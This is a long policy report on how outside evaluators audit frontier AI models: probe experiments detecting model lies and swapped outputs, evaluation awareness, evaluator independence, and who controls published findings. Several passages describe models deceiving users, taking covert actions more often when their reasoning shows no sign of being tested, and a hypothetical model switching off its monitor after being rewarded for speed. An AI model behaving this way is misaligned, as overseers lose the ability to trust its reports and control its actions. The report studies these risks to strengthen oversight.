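Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what each resource contributes. They replaced the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task from examples with known answers. They then varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They call the number of parameters "compute", which is much narrower than the computing power an evaluator needs to run a frontier model. They ran each combination 64 times.

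In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap. The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers, simple models that each took five numbers and output yes or no. If a classifier outputs yes for 60% of one group and 48% of another, its gap is 12 percentage points, and a probe that estimates 9 is off by 3. The mean absolute error is the average size of these mistakes. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error by 4 to 10 points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, but access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

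This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and anyone can see the answers. Most of the error comes from asking too few questions. When approval rates are near half, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 10 percentage points with 50 people in each group, but only about one point with 5,000.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. For example, a bank asked about an applicant its model rejected might return the verdict on a similar applicant the model accepted. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a close match that received the opposite verdict with about the same confidence.

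They scored the probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The probe scored about 0.5 when it saw only the verdict, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the classifier's confidence score raised this by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains traces of the model's real input. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

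### Catching a model in a lie

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first received a separate instruction to be truthful or to deceive, and then a user asked it whether a statement was true. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the probe's average AUROC.

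| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Almost all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. For this task, a developer reluctant to open the whole model could therefore share one layer with little loss to the auditor. This result held less well for Mistral's model, where deeper layers kept adding useful information and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model may be wrong for another.

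The researchers then tested the trained probes on new kinds of lies. In one, a model denied knowing something after the user had revealed a harmful purpose. In another, a model gave a different answer under pressure than it gave in neutral conditions. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones. On the answers given under pressure, the probes for two of the models performed at chance. When probes had access to internal layers, training them on more transcripts usually lowered their scores on the new lies slightly.

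Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned to detect whether a model had been told to lie, rather than whether it was lying. This matters to anyone auditing a frontier model because evaluators worry most about kinds of lies that nobody has examples of.

The exact figures will not carry over to a real audit. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used transcripts from a benchmark. No human decided what to ask next. The researchers needed full access to every model and the true answer to every question, which real auditors don't have. A better probe might also get more from the same resources. The experiments did not cover documents, staff interviews, training data or the length of the audit.

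The broader finding is easier to trust because there is a clear reason for it. The resource an auditor needs most depends on where the answer can be found. This also helps reconcile Goyal and colleagues' argument that data can sometimes replace access with Charnock and colleagues' view that one form of access does not seem able to replace another. Asking extra questions works well for measuring a fairness gap but poorly for finding a backdoor. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, which the evaluator would have to find by luck.

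### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an "auditing game" in which four teams of human auditors tried to discover an objective hidden in a model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

This is closer to a real audit than a probe, because people chose what to investigate and could follow up a suspicion. But it covered only one model, and only one team worked without the weights and training data. The successful teams had both, so the comparison cannot show which made the difference. If it was the data, developers are most secretive about what would help evaluators most.

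### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the institute that Miles Brundage heads, argues that this ability is making black-box tests less reliable. A deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

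A remark like that does not prove that the model behaves differently as a result. To find out, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate at which o3 took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only o3's ordinary behaviour would have underestimated how often it took covert actions when its reasoning did not mention being tested. This experiment requires editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

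Evaluators who only read a model's reasoning may also miss much of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Another method, which translates activations into words, found signs 16% of the time, even though the model had never mentioned a test. The rates vary by method, so none is an exact count.

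Apollo Research asks for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, activations and model versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for the controls that some developers use to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic damped the internal patterns associated with being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An outside evaluator without the same control would have been testing a more cautious model than Anthropic's own staff were. Apollo says outsiders should generally get whatever access the developer's internal testers had, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it.

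Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of testing, so it benefits if developers agree, but the o3 experiment supports its main point. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also argues that outside evaluators, including the US government's CAISI, lack the time and access to test for the problem rigorously. It warns that competition may push developers towards models that do not reason in readable language. Evaluators would then lose their main evidence about whether a model suspects it is being tested.

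White-box access would help evaluators deal with evaluation awareness, but it may not solve the problem. The lie-detection results suggest that a detector trained on known examples of evaluation awareness could fail on new ones. Evaluators could also suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but they would then be testing a slightly different model from the one customers will use.

### Time and computing power

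Deeper access is of little use to evaluators who have no time to use it. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can try basic prompts and run existing benchmarks, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed. Internal documents are also less useful to them than they would be over two months. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, for example when probabilities give a precise result from fewer attempts. Longer tests require more supervision from the developer's staff, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators' version is no longer the one on sale.

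Finding rare behaviour takes many runs, which require computing power. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs in Apollo's tests. An evaluator would need about 1,800 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At an assumed $5 a run, that would cost $9,000, and testing for a behaviour a hundred times rarer would cost $900,000. The usage limits on a public product can rule out testing on this scale, which is why Brundage and colleagues want developers to give auditors generous limits and enough computing power to repeat their tests.

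Reading the results also takes resources. The three investigators would each have had to read about 70 records a day to cover all the records of the Hugging Face attack themselves, and some records covered days of an agent's work. They had AI do much of the reading, which they could afford only because OpenAI supplied the computing services.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews in October 2026. In September, Anthropic had promised the same level of access as its own risk-assessment teams have.

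This arrangement differs from all three access levels, which list materials for a developer to hand over. METR's earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on such materials. An evaluator inside the company can look for evidence that nobody thought to provide, such as an old discussion of a fault that the final report does not mention.

"Employee-level" is a vague standard, however. At most large companies an engineer can open some systems and not others, so it matters which employee's access the evaluator gets. Matching the risk-assessment team's access is sensible, but evaluators will then miss anything the company keeps from that team. An employee can also be refused a document, whereas the third assurance level gives auditors authority to examine anything. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful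 oversight. Anthropic's approach still goes further than OpenAI's November agreements, which Mowshowitz thinks do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

### Theft, leaks and customers' data

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to their models. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this leak in their study of the risks of access, which drew on 39 experts and had support from Google. They rate each kind of access by how much it would help someone steal a model, rebuild it, tamper with it or get past its safeguards.

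Hurel and colleagues consider every kind of access risky to some degree. Someone who can only ask questions might use the answers to train an imitation of the model, and someone who can read the weights could copy it. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove a safeguard. Evaluators' notes also need protection, since a list of known weaknesses would help an attacker. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are only indicative.

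Most of the proposed remedies are familiar from other industries. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, log each session, limit evaluators to what their task requires, and set their accounts to expire. Evaluators can undergo background checks and delete the data afterwards. Brundage and colleagues also propose the "clean team" that companies use in mergers. Its members may read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would be useful.

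Evaluators also have to avoid leaking confidential information by accident. METR, which described its rules in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display, or telling someone that METR does not have a certain model, which lets them work out the rest by elimination.

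These rules did not prevent the theft of METR's key to public AI models the following month. Such secrecy also makes it hard for colleagues outside a project to check the work.

Customers' privacy is a separate problem, since customers have not agreed to let evaluators read their conversations. Privacy law restricts access to some data even when the developer is willing to share it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to show an auditor, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary. Transluce avoided the problem by working from anonymous patterns in real chats.

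Secure enclaves could let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it, while preventing the developer from training the model on the test questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without revealing its contents, even to the computer's owner. The developer would put in its model and the evaluator its questions, and only the results would come out. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a privacy non-profit, though only on small systems that no customer uses. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls double-blind evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as using cryptographically secure environments.

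Such tools work well for a fixed list of questions but less well for an investigator following a hunch. Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

### Why access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that outside evaluations produce useful results, now that companies have promised access to their operations. Even full access may not give an evaluator clear evidence. For example, a lie detector that reads a model's activations might catch 90% of its lies and wrongly flag 5% of its honest answers. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the detector would flag about 50 honest answers in every thousand and, 90% of the time, the lie. The evaluator would still need a way to tell which of the flagged answers, if any, was the lie.

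The Hugging Face investigators had a similar difficulty, since they could read the agents' reasoning but could not rerun the main model to test an explanation of it.

A clean result is even harder to interpret. If a team spends four months inside a company and finds nothing, the company may have no serious problem, or the team may have missed one. Developers could help settle this by repeating the auditing game with their embedded evaluators. They would give the evaluators several models with planted faults, mixed in with the real model, and count how many of the faults the evaluators find.

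Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the real model has a serious hidden fault. If one team finds eight in ten of the planted faults and nothing in the real model, that chance falls to about 5%. If another team with the same access finds one in ten of the planted faults and nothing in the real model, the chance falls only from 20% to about 18%. These figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which the lie-detection results give some reason to doubt.

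## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and can they be independent?

Finding eight in ten planted faults shows that a team can detect faults, but not that it will report a real one when doing so could harm its own interests. An evaluator is independent to the extent that it has nothing to gain or lose by reaching a different conclusion. Few evaluators of frontier models fully meet that standard. They may depend on a developer for money or access to its next model, have friends or relatives at the company, or hope to work there one day.

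### How dependence can bend an honest finding

An evaluation involves dozens of choices that an honest person could make either way. The evaluator decides how many attempts to give the model, whether a half-finished attack counts as a success, and whether to call the developer's evidence "inadequate" or "incomplete". A bias too small for the evaluator to notice can push many of these choices in the same direction.

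When developers pay their evaluators, their choice of whom to rehire can skew the findings as a whole, even if every firm reports honestly. Suppose 20 honest firms evaluate models, ten strict and ten lenient. Each year the developers drop half of the remaining strict firms and one in ten of the remaining lenient ones. After three years, about one strict firm and seven lenient ones are left, so the lenient share has risen from 50% to about 85%.

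An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access to the next model. Fear of losing that access may lead a researcher to drop a contentious question or delay a criticism. The evaluator may also need the developer's help during an investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text its AI tools could process, from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. OpenAI agreed, but a refusal would have left the investigators with much less evidence.

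An evaluator who has lunch with a developer's staff will hear a reasonable explanation for most faults and may never meet anyone the faults could hurt. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo also thinks auditors primarily need access to people, so the conversations that inform an embedded evaluator also make it harder to stay detached.

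Career prospects can influence even an evaluator with no personal ties to the company. A young researcher who hopes to work for a developer may prefer reporting a technical result that its engineers will admire to criticizing how its managers run safety reviews. Some evaluators are former employees of the developer, who know where problems are likely to be but may have to judge decisions their old colleagues made.

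These pressures can also work against the developer. A former employee may bear a grudge, and an organisation whose donors fear a catastrophe from AI may find that alarming reports help it raise money.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that auditors' findings can depend on who hires and pays them comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their pollution on three visits a year and reported to the regulator.

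Plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

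The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and those whose readings agreed least earned 35,000.

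Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old arrangement. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of all their readings were just below it, at three-quarters of the limit or more. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined.

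| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The terms of employment mattered a great deal in Gujarat, though debates about the independence of AI evaluators often focus on the evaluators' character.

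About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The average effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings count for less. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

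Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped on its own, but something else could have changed at the same time.

### What could carry over to AI

The easiest part to copy is having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator. Both changes are needed. Duflo and colleagues point out that with a central fund alone, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. A developer that paid into a common fund but still picked its evaluator could do the same.

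Repeat checks would work for some AI evaluations. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's benchmarks on the same checkpoint and see whether the scores agreed within the expected variation. The team could not use this method to check a judgment that a catastrophic risk is "low", because no instrument measures that. For such judgments, paying evaluators for accuracy could even do harm. If they earned more when a second team agreed with them, an evaluator who noticed a danger everyone else had missed would lose money by reporting it.

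Random assignment is harder to copy because it requires interchangeable evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, all measuring the same pollutants by the same methods. If a lottery assigned SecureBio's biologists to test an AI model for scheming, their report would be independent but of little value. The Gujarat plants also presumably cut their pollution because a regulator with enforcement powers would read the reports. An honest AI evaluator can provide better information, but that doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

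There may also be less room for improvement in AI. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented readings, and nobody has shown that evaluators of frontier models do anything similar. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

### METR's ties to the companies it reviews

METR has tried to stay financially independent of developers by refusing payment from them. But it accepts free use of their models, and it discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its office is in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

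Four days after Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered no, mainly because of social ties between the two organizations. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that under such rules METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

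Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. Free tokens are worth money because tokens are the main product AI companies sell. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR but admits having no proof.

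The rest of the argument is about size and power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also stop working with METR, whereas a bank cannot opt out of government supervision.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026 and disagreed with the company's public report in November, which is the best reply to the charge about their ties. Reviewers afraid to upset their friends would probably have avoided both conclusions, though we can't tell from the record whether reviewers without such ties would have been even harsher.

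Another reply is that the field is small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended, which answers the objection to that investigation, but the tie would matter in a future review of OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that their research community has always been close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluate models. Accountancy's rules would exclude many people who know how to look for scheming. This is a good reason to accept disclosed ties while other people learn the work, but it doesn't make the ties harmless.

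Developers give METR free tokens both for testing their models and for its other research. If METR had to buy the tokens it uses to test a company's model, it would be paying the company for permission to check it. Free tokens for other research are closer to a gift, because they save METR money it would otherwise spend. If METR published the value of each, readers could judge how much it would lose if a developer stopped giving.

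METR can tell the public what it finds, but Gyges is right that it cannot make Anthropic change anything. This objection applies mainly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, since METR staff had earlier been careful to say that METR had no official oversight of the developers.

The ties reduce the value of METR's reassurance but don't eliminate it. In the earlier example, a reviewer's endorsement raised the probability that a model was safe from 80% to 92%. If friendship led the reviewer to approve six in ten unsound claims instead of three, the endorsement would raise it only to 86%. An objection from the same reviewer would still deserve attention, because friendship is no reason to invent one.

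### Evaluators with other business at the company

Accenture has a more ordinary commercial relationship with Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither exists yet.

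A firm of Accenture's size can afford to lose one client more easily than a small non-profit can. But the managers in charge of the Anthropic account may still feel that they can't afford to lose it, and a hostile report could also disrupt the firm's work with Claude Code. Credit ratings provide some evidence that an evaluator's other business with a client can influence its judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

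Anthropic set out its own criteria in October. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's size helps it meet the financial criterion. It is less clear whether Accenture is operationally independent of Anthropic, because it uses Claude Code so widely.

### Government evaluators and the White House

A government institute does not need a developer's money, but politicians control its budget and appoint its leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes worries about this in the United States. The government's testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House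 had recently become involved and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more detailed account by the news site The Information in October. According to The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

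Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Defenders reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director who started in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

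Neither account identifies a finding that the White House changed. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Political pressure could explain this, but so could the loss of two directors in a few months. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The public would have less reason to suspect political pressure if an evaluator had a fixed budget and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss.

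### The open letter and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The letter sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation.

| Condition | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make rewards depend on findings. |
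| Different viewpoints | Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff. |
| Transparency | Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are limited in time and purpose. |
| No retaliation | Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and can count on continued funding after an unflattering report. |
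| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff who do comparable risk assessments see, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They can talk to staff one on one. |

Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. The letter allows developers to pay evaluators if the payment does not depend on the findings. But an evaluator who is paid the same fee for any result may still hope for a renewal. The fourth condition reflects this problem but does not specify who should provide the continued funding. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity, so some signatories work for organisations that would benefit if developers adopted it.

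The AI Evaluator Forum offers its AEF-1 standard, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", as an example of how to turn such conditions into detailed terms. METR used the standard for the Frontier Risk Report in May, Transluce used it for its mental health evaluation, and SecureBio refers to it in its principles.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules are lenient about family and friends. It requires disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling one. Donors to evaluators can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

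He illustrates the problem with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The brother also worries that he would lose future evaluations if his report were critical, so he writes a favourable one.

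A revised standard could close most of these gaps by barring people from evaluating a recent employer, banning job talks during an evaluation, and requiring evaluators to publish their main donors' stakes in AI companies. Evaluators' hope of future access is a different problem, as Bak-Coleman recognises, and disclosure cannot remove it while the developer decides whom to invite back.

### Too few evaluators

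Stricter rules would also leave fewer evaluators in a field that is already short of people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted a team as large as Apollo Research's at OpenAI, the teams would need 36 people in total, slightly more than METR's entire staff, and each team would cover only part of its company's work.

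A few closely connected organisations do much of the existing work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman found recurring names on the boards of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, and shared sources of money. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a charity that funds AI research. Bak-Coleman traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on AI risk. He counts the Center for Democracy & Technology among the exceptions.

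Shared donors do not prove that these organisations are lenient with developers. Some White House officials and AI executives distrust them too, and Axios reports that critics have singled out METR staff for ties to effective altruism as well as to the companies. Donors who worry about human extinction may prefer evaluators who look for that danger rather than, say, discrimination in hiring. Concentration also has an advantage, because an evaluator that works with four developers can survive losing one more easily than an evaluator that works with only one.

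More evaluators could come from outside this group. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, although its head of AI told Axios that many evaluations leave out critical matters, such as how often models create software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These developers have the skills, but a company that reviews a rival gains from finding fault and from learning its secrets.

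### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it would weaken | What it would leave | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The developer's power to reward or punish with fees | The developer's choice of evaluator | Someone has to run the fund |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Friendships and hopes of a job | Few teams can do any one task |
| Rotation | Friendships formed on the job | The developer's choice of successor | New teams lose hard-won knowledge |
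| Accreditation | Incompetence and known conflicts | Who pays and who chooses | Few agreed standards to test against |
| Several evaluators at once | Reliance on one team's judgment | Shared donors and assumptions | It needs more scarce people |

The Gujarat trial should make people cautious about rotation and accreditation. The state already required both, and auditors still reported 29% of readings as compliant when they were not. In AI, rotation would also lose what evaluators learn over repeated visits. The Hugging Face investigators corrected an important mistake only on their third visit, and a new team each time might have repeated it. Moving individual evaluators between companies every year or two, while their organisation stays, would limit friendships with company staff and keep more of that knowledge.

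Using several evaluators helps most when they have different donors and their staff have different training. A developer that embeds METR, Apollo Research and Transluce gets three sets of skills, but the three groups' opinions are far from fully independent. A university hospital or a consumer group would bring less expertise on scheming but would be more likely to raise an unwelcome point that the others had not considered.

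The best evidence supports combining pooled funding, assignment by an outside body, and repeat checks. The outside body could list the teams qualified to test for a particular danger and pick one at random, rather than drawing from all evaluators. Even if only two teams were on the list, the developer could not reward a lenient one by hiring it again. The developer would also have to give access to whichever team the body picked, or evaluators would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

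The body that appoints evaluators would need to be independent too. If developers ran it, they would again be choosing their own evaluators, and if a government department ran it, it could face the same questions about independence as CAISSI. A board with fixed terms, a budget set several years ahead and published reasons for each appointment would limit the influence of both developers and government.

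A developer could take a smaller step now by paying an evaluator several years' fees in advance, so that a critical report could not cost the evaluator that money. In a partial precedent from finance, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008 that required upfront payment for their ratings.

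## Who decides what the public is told?

An evaluator paid years in advance can criticise a developer without losing the fee, but may still need the developer's permission to publish the criticism. Evaluators with deep access learn things that could help a thief or a competitor, so they sign contracts that restrict what they may reveal. If a contract lets the company remove whatever it likes from the published findings, the public may learn less from a long investigation inside the company than from a modest test of the released product.

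### What the contracts control

A non-disclosure clause forbids evaluators from repeating confidential information, in their report or anywhere else. METR (2026) tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on a developer, and warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. So a researcher who has seen an unreleased model can't correct a journalist who underestimates what the company has built.

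A contract may also let the developer read a draft, which helps it correct mistakes. For the Frontier Risk Report in May, METR sent the four companies a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval, which let the company block the whole report.

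A right of redaction lets the developer remove particular passages but not suppress the rest. The developer may also get a delay, so that it can fix a flaw before attackers read about it. A delay with no end date would let it block publication indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details.

Some evaluators also have the right to say that a developer removed something. How much this helps depends on how specific they are. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its researcher Lucas Sato listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material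 highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment and that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

### One finding under three contracts

Suppose an evaluator studies 400 runs in which a model works on a company's own software. In 14 of them, the model switches off the program that monitors it, and the company's alarm misses nine of the 14. Training records suggest that the model began doing this when the company started rewarding it for finishing quickly.

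| The developer's rights | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | The developer monitors its models and has agreed to several improvements. Or nothing at all. |
| Redaction, which the evaluator may disclose | The model sometimes switched off its monitor, and the alarm missed most of these cases. The developer removed the figures and the likely cause, and our conclusion depends on both. |
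| No control over publication | The model switched off its monitor in 14 of 400 runs, and the alarm missed nine. The habit probably came from a reward for speed. Here is the command the model used. |

Another researcher would need the last version to compare the 3.5% rate with that of other models or to dispute the explanation. But that version would also show an attacker how to defeat the monitor. A responsible evaluator would leave out the command until the company had fixed the fault, even if the contract allowed the evaluator to publish it.

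A developer with approval rights may never use them. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But the right to veto still makes a collection of reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't tell a blocked review from one that nobody commissioned. If three of ten reviews are critical and the company blocks two of those, readers will see one critical review out of eight, or 12.5% instead of 30%.

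### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. OpenAI then published principles by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company manages the risks of some activity adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. Assessors would ask whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards deception, and they would test whether the safeguards withstand attack.

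Under these principles, a developer gets time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions. The evaluator can refuse a request, but the refusal would matter only if the contract gave the evaluator the final say.

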